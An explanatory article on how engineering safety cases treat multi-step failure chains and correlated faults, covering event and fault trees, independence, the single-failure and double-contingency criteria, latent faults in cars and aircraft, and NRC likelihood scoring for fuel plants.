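# How safety cases treat multi-step failure chains with correlated faults

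## Safety cases, failure chains and the meaning of independence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear power stations, chemical works, oil platforms and railways write safety cases, and an independent reviewer, often a state regulator, examines them. Much of the argument concerns accidents that need several things to go wrong in sequence. If the failures are rare and unrelated, an analyst can multiply their probabilities, and the product soon becomes very small. But failures are often related. One technician may miscalibrate every instrument, or one flood may reach every pump. Such failures are correlated, which means that they happen together more often than multiplication predicts, sometimes thousands of times more often.

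### Who writes the case and who checks it

The organisation that runs the hazard writes the safety case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British nuclear safety regulator, calls this organisation the dutyholder, and according to ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), it also owns the case. The reason is practical as well as legal. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, argued that only the operator knows an installation well enough to analyse it, and that the arrangement needs a competent, independent regulator with the power to prohibit the activity. He also warned that some well-managed installations have poor safety cases, while some poor installations have cases that make them look better than they are.

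Inspectors following ONR's *Safety cases* guidance look for a trail from claims through arguments to evidence. A claim might be that reactor fuel stays intact, and so contains its radioactive products, in normal operation and in the faults that designers anticipate. The arguments connect that claim to calculations, test results and operating records. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying the method to AI and lists objectives, arguments, evidence and scope as the four components of a safety case. It also puts the burden of proof on the writer, since the reader should assume the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. An analyst who multiplies failure probabilities has the same burden, because they are claiming that the failures are independent.

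The UK nuclear industry was an early user of safety cases. In 1957 a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale caught fire, and Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* traces the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and its nuclear inspectorate to that accident. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to the nuclear industry to 1965. British chemical manufacturers had to prepare written safety reports from 1984, after the explosion at Flixborough and the chemical release at Seveso in Italy. Offshore operators had to prepare safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988, which killed 167 men.

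Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. In *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) reviewed practice in six UK industries and noted criticism that bad safety cases had encouraged a tick-box attitude and so contributed to accidents.

### Failure chains and barriers

As an example, an operator mistakenly keeps filling a storage tank for too long once every ten years on average. Three level switches of the same make are near the top of the tank, and any one of them can stop the flow. Each switch fails to act once in 100 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the liquid reaches the switch and the switch should act.

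The mistaken overfill is the initiating event, the first departure from normal operation. Each switch is a barrier, meaning a safeguard, such as a device or procedure, that must fail before things can get worse. The whole series of events, from the operator's mistake through three failed switches to liquid on the ground, is a failure chain. Nuclear engineers usually call this an "accident sequence" or "fault sequence".

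Defence in depth means relying on several barriers, so that safety survives the failure of some of them. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, sets out five levels, which follow International Atomic Energy Agency standards. First, conservative design prevents abnormal operation. Second, controls and alarms catch a departure from normal operation before it escalates. Third, protective systems deal with the faults that the designers planned for. Fourth, further measures limit a severe accident that goes beyond those plans. Fifth, emergency response reduces the harm if radioactive material escapes. The draft's headline principle describes the barriers as "multiple" and "independent", but the explanation beneath it calls for the levels to be independent of one another only "where possible". ONR closed its consultation on 18 September 2026, and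 its *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gives December as the expected date of the final text.

### Event trees, fault trees and cut sets

Analysts record failure chains in two kinds of diagram. An event tree runs forward in time. The analyst writes the initiating event on the left and splits the line at each barrier, with one branch for success and one for failure. For the tank, the chain ends as soon as one switch stops the flow, so the tree has four end points: the first, second or third switch stops the flow, or the tank overflows.

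A fault tree starts from the unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works backward to the failures that could produce it. Logic gates connect these events. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, while an OR gate needs only one. For the tank, "overflow" sits above an AND gate whose four inputs are the overfill and the failure of each switch. The analyst may place an OR gate beneath each switch failure, since a switch can fail through a stuck float, a broken wire or a loss of power.

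Bell Laboratories developed the fault tree in 1961 for the launch control system of the Minuteman missile, according to *Common Cause Failure Modeling* by Stott, Britton and colleagues. Event trees entered risk assessment with WASH-1400, the 1975 American study of reactor safety. The main contributors to the risk calculated in that study were seemingly minor events such as small coolant leaks, along with human error and common-cause events, according to a passage from Thomas Wellock's history of the study in the American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025). Catastrophic failure of the reactor vessel was not a main contributor.

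A cut set is a set of failures that together are enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if no member can be dropped. The tank as drawn so far has one minimal cut set, consisting of the overfill and the three switch failures. Stott and colleagues work through a different arrangement of three similar components, A, B and C, of which two must work. Any two failures defeat the system, so the minimal cut sets are A with B, A with C, and B with C. If the components fail independently, each with probability 0.01, each pair has probability 0.0001 and the three pairs add up to 0.0003. This sum is slightly too high because every pair includes the case in which all three components fail, so that case is counted three times. The exact value is 0.000298, and analysts usually accept the difference when failures are rare.

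Stott and colleagues then let components fail from shared causes, and the list grows from three minimal cut sets to seven. Three of the new ones are causes that each disable a pair of components, and the fourth is a cause that disables all three. Each is a single event, so its probability is not multiplied by the small probability of a second failure. Similarly, if the tank's three switches draw power from one supply and cannot act without it, the overfill and the loss of that supply form a cut set with only two members, which an analyst will miss if the diagram omits the supply.

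No analyst can examine every combination of failures in a real plant. A hundred components give 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and 3,921,225 sets of four. The same combination may also be harmless at full power and dangerous during maintenance. Analysts reduce the work by grouping initiating events that the same safety measures protect against, and then by excluding some combinations. Some exclusion rules set how many failures the analyst must assume at once. Others exclude chains that are too improbable to be credible, and each industry has its own test for this. Excluding a combination as too improbable requires a probability for the whole combination, which analysts cannot get from records of single components unless they also know how the failures are related.

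### What independence means

Two failures A and B are independent if

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

where P stands for probability. An equivalent form is often easier to check against a real plant. For any two events, the probability of both is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Set the two right-hand sides equal, divide by P(A), which must not be zero, and the result is

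P(B given A) = P(B)

Knowing that A has happened leaves the probability of B where it was.

Independence requires more than the absence of any influence between A and B. Suppose that the liquid in the tank foams on one day in ten, that each switch fails one time in ten on those days, and that the switches never fail on other days. No switch affects another. Over all days, each switch still fails with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so its test record looks the same as before. But two given switches both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, ten times what independence predicts. The second form of the definition explains the difference. If the first switch has failed, the liquid must be foaming, so the chance that the second fails is one in ten.

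With three failures the condition becomes stricter again. The general rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

and the last term must equal plain P(C) before anyone may multiply the three single probabilities. Checking the failures in pairs does not settle it. Toss two coins, and let A be heads on the first, B heads on the second, and C the two coins matching. Each pair of these events is independent, yet A and B together guarantee C, and the chance of all three is one in four where multiplication gives one in eight.

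Engineers can provide more than one barrier in several ways, none of which is the same as independence. Redundancy means having more components than the job needs. The three switches are redundant because one would do, but their number gives no information about how they fail. According to ONR, redundancy protects against independent failures but not against errors in design, software, manufacture or maintenance, or a large fire or flood, that affect every copy. Common-cause failures are failures of two or more components, at or near the same time, from one shared cause. ONR says that these failures, rather than the number of copies, limit how reliable a redundant system can be.

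Physical separation protects against fewer causes. Switches on opposite sides of the tank may survive a local fire, but they can still fail together if a technician gives them the same wrong setting. Different names are even weaker evidence of independence. A "high-level alarm" and an "emergency trip" on a drawing may take their signal from the same float, and two brands of switch may contain the same part from one supplier. Diversity, the use of different designs, methods or suppliers for one function, removes more of what the barriers share. In its draft, ONR prefers detection through different measured quantities for the most important safety systems. On the tank, one device could sense the height of the liquid and another could weigh it, although a single maintenance contractor could still leave both out of order.

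### The tank calculation

If the three switches fail independently of one another and of the overfill, the overflow frequency is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001 per year

or one in ten million per year. The first number is a frequency (one overfill in ten years) and the other three are probabilities per demand, so the product is a frequency. The event tree divides the 0.1 overfills a year among its four end points:

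| What happens after the overfill | Frequency per year, if independent |
|---|---|
| The first switch stops the flow | 0.099 |
| The first fails and the second stops the flow | 0.00099 |
| The first two fail and the third stops the flow | 0.0000099 |
| All three fail and the tank overflows | 0.0000001 |

One in ten million per year is also the typical cut-off in ONR's draft for the fault sequences that a high-hazard nuclear site must include in its design basis analysis, the conservative demonstration that the plant tolerates faults. A figure of this size can therefore determine whether a chain receives that analysis.

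The records of the individual switches only limit the range of possible probabilities that all three fail together. If each switch fails once in 100 demands, that probability can be anywhere from zero to 0.01. At the upper end, the switches always fail together and the tank overflows once in a thousand years, ten thousand times as often as the calculation predicts. With the foaming liquid, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, and the overflow frequency is one in 100,000 per year.

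Nobody can count overflows for ten million years to find out which of these figures is right, so the support has to come from knowledge of the tank, the switches and the people who maintain them. The operator's mistake must not share a cause with the switch failures, as it would if a power cut blanked the level gauge and also disabled the switches. The switches must not all depend on one valve that can stick open. When the tank is overfilling and two switches have failed, the third must still have a 99 per cent chance of acting, and the safety case needs evidence that this holds for three switches of the same make, in the same liquid and under the same maintenance.

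## Rules that fix how many failures must be assumed

Several industries limit the combinations an analyst must consider by fixing in advance how many failures to assume. The designer shows that the plant stays safe after any one failure, or any one upset, and may leave out larger combinations. These rules require few or no probabilities, but they do require a definition of "one failure", which differs between industries.

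### One failure in a reactor

The single-failure criterion for US reactors dates from 1971, when the Atomic Energy Commission adopted general design criteria for nuclear plants. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), keeps the criteria on file as *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, and they were still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026. The single-failure criterion requires a safety system to do its job after the initiating event even if any one of its components fails. The analyst assumes the initiating event, the damage that follows directly from it, and the failure of one component, checks that the remaining components can still do the job, and then repeats the analysis for the next component.

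Criterion 17 of *10 CFR 50 App A* requires a plant to have a connection to the grid and its own power supply, each sufficient without the other. The plant's own supply must also survive a single failure. Suppose a plant has two emergency diesel generators, either of which can carry the whole load. The analyst assumes the loss of the grid and one generator. The design passes because the other generator is enough, and the analyst need not consider the loss of both generators.

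In SECY-77-439, a 1977 paper for the commissioners, the NRC staff explained that the single-failure criterion was meant to make safety systems reliable by requiring redundancy. Designers could apply it without failure statistics, which mattered in 1971, four years before the WASH-1400 reactor risk study.

Under the definition, several failures that result from one occurrence count as a single failure. If the three switches on the storage tank share a power supply, the loss of that supply is one failure and the tank does not meet the criterion. The definition also covers passive components, such as pipes, which do their job without moving or changing state. Designers must assume passive failures in electrical systems, but the regulation left open the conditions for assuming them in fluid systems. The staff wrote in SECY-77-439 that most passive failures in fluid systems were improbable enough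 to leave out once the initiating event had happened. The criterion therefore includes some judgement about likelihood, although its users do not have to calculate anything.

### Two contingencies around fissile material

Plants that handle enriched uranium or plutonium have to prevent criticality accidents, in which the material begins a self-sustaining chain reaction and gives off a burst of radiation. The double contingency principle in the American standard ANSI/ANS-8.1 recommends that such an accident should require "at least two unlikely, independent, and concurrent changes in process conditions". The analyst identifies every credible change of this kind, called a contingency, and shows that the material stays subcritical (unable to sustain a chain reaction) after each one. The analyst does not have to show this for combinations of two contingencies.

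The US Department of Energy standard DOE-STD-3007, *Guidelines for Preparing Criticality Safety Evaluations at Department of Energy Nonreactor Nuclear Facilities* (McKamy, Reynolds and Wilson, 2007), explains how to apply the principle. It defines an "unlikely" event as one that engineers do not expect more than once in the lifetime of a facility. It leaves the assessment of likelihood to engineering judgement because reliable statistics are generally lacking.

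The analyst also has to describe the contingency precisely. The Department of Energy's guide for reviewers, *DOE-STD-1134-99* (1999), gives the example of a worker who puts too much material in a container. If the analysis lists the contingency as "overbatch", any excess, however small, has to be unlikely, and small excesses probably are not. Listing it as "double batching" instead sets a limit that the analyst can defend.

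At the American gaseous diffusion plants, which enriched uranium, inspectors found analysts using an unlikely event as one of the two contingencies without identifying any controls that made it unlikely. The NRC's *NMSS-0021* records a dispute over this at the Portsmouth plant in Ohio, where the analysis treated the failure of a bank of evaporators as unlikely even though the evaporators had failed before. The NRC held that, apart from external events such as earthquakes and floods, few events are unlikely without particular equipment or procedures to make them so. If the analysis does not name that equipment or those procedures, nobody can place them under the plant's system for controlling changes or be sure that they will remain available and reliable. The plant operator consulted the standards body, which agreed with the NRC.

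The NRC did not pursue the issue after January 2001. It considered the safety significance low, believed the misreading was limited to these plants, and expected new regulations to require more systematic analysis.

"Independent" also has a specific meaning here. McKamy and colleagues interpret the principle as a call to control two separate process parameters, physical properties such as the mass of material, its shape or its distance from other material. In their example, one contingency is a container with a double batch. Four controls make this unlikely, including a weighing procedure and a check by a second operator. Because all four controls limit mass, they support only one contingency, and the analyst needs another. The example's second contingency is four containers touching, which involves spacing instead of mass.

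Failures to control two different parameters can still share a cause. In the same example, the controls for mass and the controls for spacing both include a review of the safety limits before the job starts. If the supervisor leads that review from an outdated sheet, both contingencies become more likely on the same day. McKamy and colleagues tell analysts to consider whether controls could fail in a common way, but the two-parameter test does not detect that possibility.

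"Concurrent" means that the two changes exist at the same time, even if they began at different times. If the double batch has been on the shelf for a month when someone pushes another container against it, the material will react as it would if both mistakes had just happened.

### Double jeopardy in chemical plants

Chemical companies often examine their plants with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through the process section by section and asks what would happen if, for example, a flow stopped or reversed. Teams call a scenario that needs two independent causes at the same time "double jeopardy", and many leave such scenarios out.

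The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, accepts the exclusion when both causes would have to occur at almost the same instant. It puts the likelihood at about one in 10,000 per year, unless the causes are related. Its example is a pair of pumps that feed hot oil into a high-pressure reactor. If one stops, production falls, but if both stop, oil may flow backward into a tank built for a tenth of the pressure. Two random pump failures at once would be double jeopardy, but a power cut stops both pumps, so the team should record "power loss" as a single cause. The company might then give one pump a different drive.

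The exclusion applies to causes, not to failures of safeguards. On the storage tank, the mistaken overfill is the only cause, and the three switches are safeguards against it. A team that excluded the overflow because it takes four failures would exclude the scenario the company bought the switches to prevent.

The hydrogen-safety website H2Tools describes a team that made this kind of mistake. A new safety coordinator joined a hazard study and found her colleagues discarding scenarios because they required several failures. The team leader replied that the site had worked this way for years without objection from auditors or government inspectors. The team had also recorded milder consequences for some scenarios by assuming that safeguards would work because they had never failed. H2Tools agrees with the coordinator and notes that the Bhopal disaster involved up to seven failures, some of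 them in safeguards that were not independent.

A scenario that requires two separate failures may still deserve attention. The Process Improvement Institute calls it "definitely wrong" to dismiss all such scenarios as not credible, because the first failure can persist for a long time before the second occurs. It cites the 2008 accident at Bayer CropScience in West Virginia, where it sees no direct common cause but thinks that tired workers and poor procedures made several errors more likely. By its count, 80 per cent of major accident scenarios occur during start-up, shutdown and maintenance during operation, and a team that studies only normal running will miss them.

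### Latent failures and test intervals

A latent failure stays undetected until a test or a demand reveals it. For example, a level switch with a stuck float looks like a working one until the liquid reaches it. The first of two "concurrent" failures may therefore have happened years before the second, so the analyst has to consider how long the first could have gone undetected.

Suppose a device fails at an average rate of λ per year, and a technician tests it every T years and repairs it if necessary. When λT is small, the chance of a failure during one interval is about λT. The failure is about equally likely to come at any point in the interval, so the device then stays out of action for half the interval on average, or T/2. The average unavailability, the fraction of time for which the device would not work, is the chance of a failure times its average duration, divided by the length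 of the interval:

average unavailability ≈ λT × (T/2) ÷ T = λT/2

A device that fails on average once in 50 years has a failure rate of 0.02 per year. It is out of action about 1 per cent of the time if it is tested yearly, and about 10 per cent if it is tested every ten years. (The approximation is slightly high for the ten-year interval; the exact figure for a constant failure rate is 9.4 per cent.) The formula also holds only if the test finds every fault. A fault that the test cannot detect remains until a real demand on the device.

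Now take two independent events, each expected once in 50 years. In a plant with a life of 40 years, both might pass as "unlikely". The frequency with which the second event arrives while the first is still present depends on how soon someone notices the first:

| How long the first event can persist | Second event arrives while the first is present |
|---|---|
| Staff notice and correct it after one day | About once in 900,000 years |
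| A yearly test reveals it | About once in 5,000 years |
| A test every ten years reveals it | About once in 500 years |

An analyst who only counts contingencies finds two in every row.

Testing can also correlate failures that have no physical cause in common. Each switch on the storage tank fails once in 100 demands, which corresponds to one failure in 50 years with yearly testing. If a technician tests all three switches on the same day, all three are almost certain to work the next morning, but a year later each has had twelve months in which to fail. Like the foaming liquid in the earlier example, the time since the test raises the failure probability of every switch together. If λ is each switch's failure rate and T is the time between tests, the probability that all three are out of action, averaged over the year, is about (λT)³/4, or two in a million. Multiplying the three switches'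 average probabilities gives (λT/2)³, or one in a million, which is too low by half. With ten years between tests, the probability that all three are out of action is about 800 times as high as with yearly tests.

Testing the switches on different dates removes this effect and makes a technician less likely to repeat one mistake on all of them. The Process Improvement Institute says aircraft used to lose two, three or even four engines on a single flight after one mechanic had worked on them all on the same day. It says American regulators responded by requiring airlines to stagger the work.

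### Two faults in cars and aircraft

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, deals with latent faults directly. It distinguishes faults that can cause a dangerous failure on their own from faults that do so only in combination with another, independent fault. For example, a car may have a processor that controls the steering and a second chip that monitors the processor and shuts it down if it malfunctions. If the monitoring chip fails, the car is unaffected until the processor also fails. Engineers must analyse such pairs, but they may treat combinations of three or more faults as safe unless the design gives them a reason to think those combinations matter.

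Whether a pair of faults is acceptable depends partly on whether anyone would notice the first one. ISO 26262 calls a fault latent if neither the car's own checks nor the driver would detect it within a set time. For functions with the strictest safety requirements, the standard's first target is that at least 99 per cent of the relevant hardware faults, weighted by how often they occur, should be unable to cause danger alone. The second is that at least 90 per cent of the faults that cannot cause danger alone, weighted the same way, should not be latent. A self-test at every start helps to meet the second target, since a failed monitor then goes unnoticed for one journey at most. Both targets cover random hardware faults, and engineers have to look for shared causes in a separate analysis.

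The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that no single failure, however rare, cause a catastrophic failure in a large aircraft, meaning one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. A catastrophic failure must also be "extremely improbable", which the FAA has traditionally taken to mean a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Both requirements are in section 25.1309 of its regulations, which it amended in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The FAA accidentally dropped the explicit ban on single failures in 1970, but manufacturers continued to observe it.

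The FAA's accompanying guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), uses an unusually strict definition of a single failure, which includes any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent. If two hydraulic pumps might fail from the same contaminated fluid, the manufacturer must count their failures as one until it shows that they are independent. Under the reactor criterion, by contrast, an analyst who overlooks the shared fluid can count two failures without proving independence.

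The main change in 2024 concerned pairs in which one failure could stay latent for more than one flight. The FAA cites Lauda Air Flight 004, which crashed after two failures in the system that reverses engine thrust for braking. After the crash, the FAA ordered a third lock for the system, so the same accident would require three failures. Under the amended rule, manufacturers must add this kind of protection where practical. Otherwise, the pair must meet two further limits. The probability that the latent failure is present may not exceed one in 1,000, and once it is present, the chance of a catastrophe from the remaining failures may not exceed about one in 100,000 per flight hour. European regulators had adopted equivalent limits in 2020.

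The limits exclude some pairs that look perfectly acceptable on average. Each pair below meets the one-in-a-billion requirement if its failures are independent:

| Probability that the latent failure is present | Frequency of the second failure, per flight hour | Result under the two limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 million | Fails, because the latent failure is too common |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | Passes |
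| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Passes |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | Fails, because the second failure is too frequent |

In the last case, very few aircraft would have the latent failure, but those few would fly with a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster every hour without the crew or the airline knowing. A pair of failures that only just met both limits would still fail the overall requirement, since 1/1,000 × 1/100,000 is one in 100 million, ten times the allowed probability.

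The FAA had first proposed a broader limit, under which the rate of every significant latent failure, multiplied by the longest time it could stay hidden, should be no more than one in 1,000. A lock that fails once in a million flight hours would then need an inspection at least every 1,000 hours. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would apply even to a latent failure that could do harm only in combination with three or four others. The FAA moved the limit into its guidance as one possible way to comply. It also waived the duty to eliminate a latent failure, or shorten the time it stays hidden, if the system meets its probability requirements even when that failure is assumed to be present.

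Because these calculations depend on inspections, manufacturers must include the necessary ones in the aircraft's mandatory maintenance limits. The FAA illustrates their importance with Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in 2000, killing all 88 people on board, after a part of the tail's control mechanism wore out from too little lubrication.

### The case for counting and the warning against it

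A counting rule is simple to state and to check. Two reviewers with the same drawing can agree on whether one failed pump leaves the reactor without cooling, even if their estimates of how often pumps fail would differ by a factor of 100. A designer also can't avoid analysing a failure by assigning it a very low probability. In criticality safety, the Department of Energy's guide told reviewers not to worry about numerical probabilities of human error and noted that nobody had compiled failure rates for most of the processes in the department's plants. Reviewers had to rely on professional judgement about what was unlikely.

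Aviation has also replaced a probability argument with an assumed failure. Manufacturers could once try to show that a jammed flight control was extremely improbable, but the FAA found that they generally could not do so, except for jams just before landing. Since 2024, they have had to assume that the jam happens and show that the aircraft can still land safely. They must also show that any further failures that would prevent a safe landing have a combined probability of no more than one in 1,000.

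This simple criterion does not account for how likely failures are. Suppose each of the two diesel generators in the earlier example fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. Independent failures would then disable both once in a million attempts. If each fails once in ten attempts, independent failures would disable both once in 100. The plant passes the single-failure criterion in either case. One delivery of bad fuel could also stop both engines, and the NRC's *Issue 145* notes that risk studies of reactors routinely find common-cause failures to be important contributors to risk. The criterion counts the bad fuel as one failure, but analysts will check for it only if they have thought of it.

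The number of errors is also easy to inflate. An operator who misreads a gauge, writes down the wrong value and passes it to a supervisor has arguably made three errors, or one error with two consequences. If a safety case could exclude any accident that needed three errors, its author would have a reason to count each small step as a separate error.

McKamy and colleagues warn against this use of counting in DOE-STD-3007. An analyst who claims that a criticality accident is not credible may not simply point to double contingency, and "should not rely on simplistic formulas" based on the number of controls or contingencies. Their examples are formulas that equate "not credible" with three concurrent contingencies or with the failure of four controls. Such formulas leave out how reliable each control is. Four independent controls that each fail one time in ten all fail together once in 10,000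 demands, while four that each fail one time in 1,000 do so once in a trillion.

McKamy and colleagues ask instead for a technical argument that names the equipment and procedures on which the claim depends. The argument may succeed with only one controlled parameter. For example, a storeroom may control only mass, by keeping its inventory well below the smallest amount of uranium that could sustain a chain reaction in any arrangement. Adding controls on spacing would increase the number of controlled parameters without making the conclusion much stronger, but a mistake in the inventory could overturn it. For this reason, the standard also recommends formal controls to keep the accident not credible for as long as the facility operates. The department issued a new edition in 2017. Its *Reaffirmation of DOE-STD-3007-2017* found that this edition needed no essential updates.

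## When a sequence may be dismissed as not credible

Even with rules about the number of failures, analysts must still decide which events are credible. Under American regulations for nuclear fuel plants, the operator does not have to provide any barrier against an accident judged not credible.

### The duty to control credible accidents

Section 70.61 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *§ 70.61 Performance requirements*) applies to plants that hold enough enriched uranium or plutonium for a self-sustaining chain reaction. The operator must make every credible high-consequence event "highly unlikely" or reduce the harm it would do. High consequences include a radiation dose of 1 sievert or more to a worker and a chemical exposure that could endanger a worker's life. Events with intermediate consequences, such as a worker dose between 0.25 and 1 sievert, need only be "unlikely".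 A separate paragraph requires every process to stay subcritical under normal and credible abnormal conditions.

Any barrier that the operator needs in order to comply becomes an "item relied on for safety". The operator must keep it available and reliable, and report changes to it. An event that is not credible creates none of these duties.

The regulations leave operators to define "credible", "unlikely" and "highly unlikely", subject to the NRC's approval. In a 2010 comparison of analysis methods, NRC staff wrote that the Commission had not defined the two likelihood terms numerically because a single definition might not suit every plant. The NRC proposed changes to its fuel-plant regulations in June 2026. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs* (2026) lists faster construction and clearer rules on physical protection among the aims. Section 70.61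 was still in force in July.

### Three tests for "not credible"

The NRC's *Standard Review Plan for Fuel Cycle Facilities License Applications* (NUREG-1520) lists three tests that reviewers may accept for showing that an event is not credible, and the event has to pass only one.

- **Rare event.** An external event, such as an earthquake or an aircraft crash, has a frequency that the operator can conservatively estimate at less than once in a million years.
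- **No motive.** A departure from the normal process would take "many unlikely events or errors for which there is no reason or motive".
- **Physical law.** A convincing argument shows that physical laws make the departure impossible or extremely unlikely.

The NRC also warns against circular reasoning. Suppose the storage tank is in a fuel plant and an overflow could kill a worker. The operator argues that an overflow is not credible because it would take a mistake and three failed switches, so the switches need not be items relied on for safety. The plant could then stop testing the switches, or remove one during a refit, and an overflow would become much more likely. The NRC therefore does not allow a claim that an event is not credible to depend on any plant feature that could credibly fail or that a later change could make ineffective. The operator may still use the switches to show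 that an overflow is highly unlikely, but must then maintain them as items relied on for safety.

Arguments from physical law must meet the same condition. If the vessel that feeds the tank holds less than the tank, one delivery cannot make an empty tank overflow. But the company could later install a larger vessel, so this argument depends on the design as well as physics. The force of gravity and the maximum density of a material are safer assumptions, because nobody at the plant can change them.

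Some accidents are credible but already highly unlikely without any barriers, because they begin with a rare external event. These need no safety items either, but the operator must provide evidence that their frequency is low. The NRC expects that operators will rarely succeed in claiming an event is not credible. It says the demonstration must be convincing without relying on any designated safety items, which is typically possible only for external events known to be extremely unlikely.

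### Many unlikely errors and no motive

The no-motive test is the closest of the three to the usual argument that a long chain of failures is not credible. It requires "many" events or errors, but the NRC does not say how many, so an analyst can inflate the count, as they can under other counting rules.

Each event or error must also be unlikely. Since the claim cannot depend on features that might fail, the analyst has to explain why a worker would be unlikely to make the mistake even without, for example, an interlock that blocks it. In an appendix, the NRC refers to "human actions or errors" instead of "events or errors". The difference matters because equipment has no motives, so the condition about motive would never rule out a list of equipment failures.

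Analysts can dismiss few sequences of human error under this condition, because they must consider a wide range of motives, short of intent to cause harm. A worker may skip a check to finish a shift on time, to avoid reporting a spill or to help a colleague. The NRC adds that analysts should treat it as credible that untrained staff may be completely ignorant of safe procedures. Someone who doesn't know a rule can break it repeatedly without any motive.

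The test has no explicit condition on independence, although motive is one reason errors may not be independent. Suppose an accident requires a worker to skip four checks, and workers skip each check in one job out of 100. Multiplying these rates gives one accident in 100 million jobs. But if a deadline leads the worker to skip all four checks in one job out of 1,000, accidents are at least 100,000 times as frequent as this estimate. Looking for motives would reveal this problem, but not a misprinted label that leads an honest, careful worker to make the same mistake at every step.

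Analysts may leave out intent to cause harm, so passing the test also gives no assurance about sabotage, in which one person would choose all the steps.

Finally, the operator may not dismiss a sequence that has occurred at any fuel plant. The lack of a past occurrence is only weak evidence that a sequence is not credible. NRC's *Qualitative Criteria for Evaluation of Likelihood*, draft guidance from 2005, points out that 30 years without a criticality accident do not show that a particular component rarely fails, because it may have failed several times without causing an accident. Whether a sequence counts as having occurred also depends on how narrowly the analyst describes it. Workers have put too much uranium in a vessel, but they may never have done so in a particular vessel during a night shift.

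### Adding scores

If a chain is credible, the operator has to show that it is unlikely enough. According to NRC staff, fuel plants had completed nine of these analyses by 2010. Two used calculated frequencies extensively, one relied on qualitative criteria, and the rest used a scoring method like the example in NUREG-1520.

Each score is an exponent of ten. An event that happens about once in ten years scores -1, and a barrier that fails once in 100 demands scores -2. The analyst adds the scores for the initiating event and each barrier failure. A total of -5 or lower (at most one in 100,000 per year) is "highly unlikely", and -4 or lower (at most one in 10,000 per year) is "unlikely". NRC's *Use of Appendix A Risk Index Methodology* describes these values as approximate orders of magnitude, not strict limits.

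For the storage tank, the overfill scores -1 and each of the three switches scores -2:

-1 - 2 - 2 - 2 = -7

This is the earlier multiplication in another form, since

10⁻¹ × 10⁻² × 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷ per year

Adding the exponents multiplies the probabilities, so it assumes that the failures are independent.

Analysts can base a score on the type of barrier or on its record. For the frequency of failures, the NRC gives these examples:

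| Score | Record |
|---|---|
| -1 | A few failures may occur in the plant's lifetime |
| -2 | No failure of this type at the plant in 30 years |
| -3 | No failures in 30 years among tens of similar items in the industry |
| -4 | No failures in 30 years among hundreds of similar items in the industry |

The NRC says that evidence rarely justifies a score of -4. Even -2 can be optimistic, because it corresponds to one failure in 100 years, while a device that fails once in 30 years on average still has a 37 per cent chance of a clean 30-year record. Scores below -1 for barriers also require high-quality maintenance, audits and control of changes. Without these, someone might alter the barrier or let it deteriorate.

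Confusing probabilities with frequencies can produce a much larger error. In one of the NRC's examples, workers have to sample a solution before moving it to another tank, and they fail to do so properly once in 100 transfers. The probability scores -2. But if the plant makes 100 transfers a year, the mistake happens about once a year and should score 0 as an initiating event. Using -2 would make the accident look 100 times less frequent than it is.

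The order of events can matter as well. The NRC gives the example of a blender of uranium powder, in which a criticality accident requires both a large leak of powder and water on the floor. If the powder leaks first, the leak scores -1, the time before workers clear it up (about an hour) scores -4, and water arriving in that time scores -2, for a total of -7. If the water comes first, it scores -2, the time it stays (about eight hours) scores -3, and a powder leak in that time scores -1, for a total of -6. The second sequence involves the same failures but is ten times as frequent because the water stays longer.

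### Correcting for shared causes

The NRC's draft guidance allows analysts to add scores only if the barriers are independent. It lists conditions under which two devices are almost never independent, such as measuring the same quantity with the same model of hardware, relying on the same power supply, or standing where one fire could reach both. The tank's three switches are of the same make and measure the same liquid level, so they meet at least the first of these conditions. Analysts therefore cannot use the total of -7 unless the operator provides further evidence to justify an exception.

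For two barriers, the NRC divides the probability of failure into two parts:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + P(A and B fail from a shared cause)

The analyst may ignore the second part only if it is at least 100 times smaller than the first. This condition becomes very demanding as barriers are added. Each of the tank's switches fails once in 100 demands, so two would fail independently once in 10,000 demands, and a shared cause would have to disable both no more than once in a million. For all three switches, the limit would be once in 100 million demands. An operator can hardly confirm such low rates by testing the switches.

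If the operator cannot meet this condition, the score has to reflect the shared causes. The possibilities for the tank are far apart:

| How the three switches fail | Total score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | -7 | Highly unlikely |
| Together on foaming days, as in the earlier example | -5 | Highly unlikely, but only just |
| Always together | -3 | Not even unlikely |

According to NRC staff, some plants took no credit for a second barrier that might share a cause with the first, while others applied a correction factor. If the tank's operator takes credit for only one switch, the score is -3. Reaching -5 would require another barrier that is independent of the switch and fails no more than once in 100 demands.

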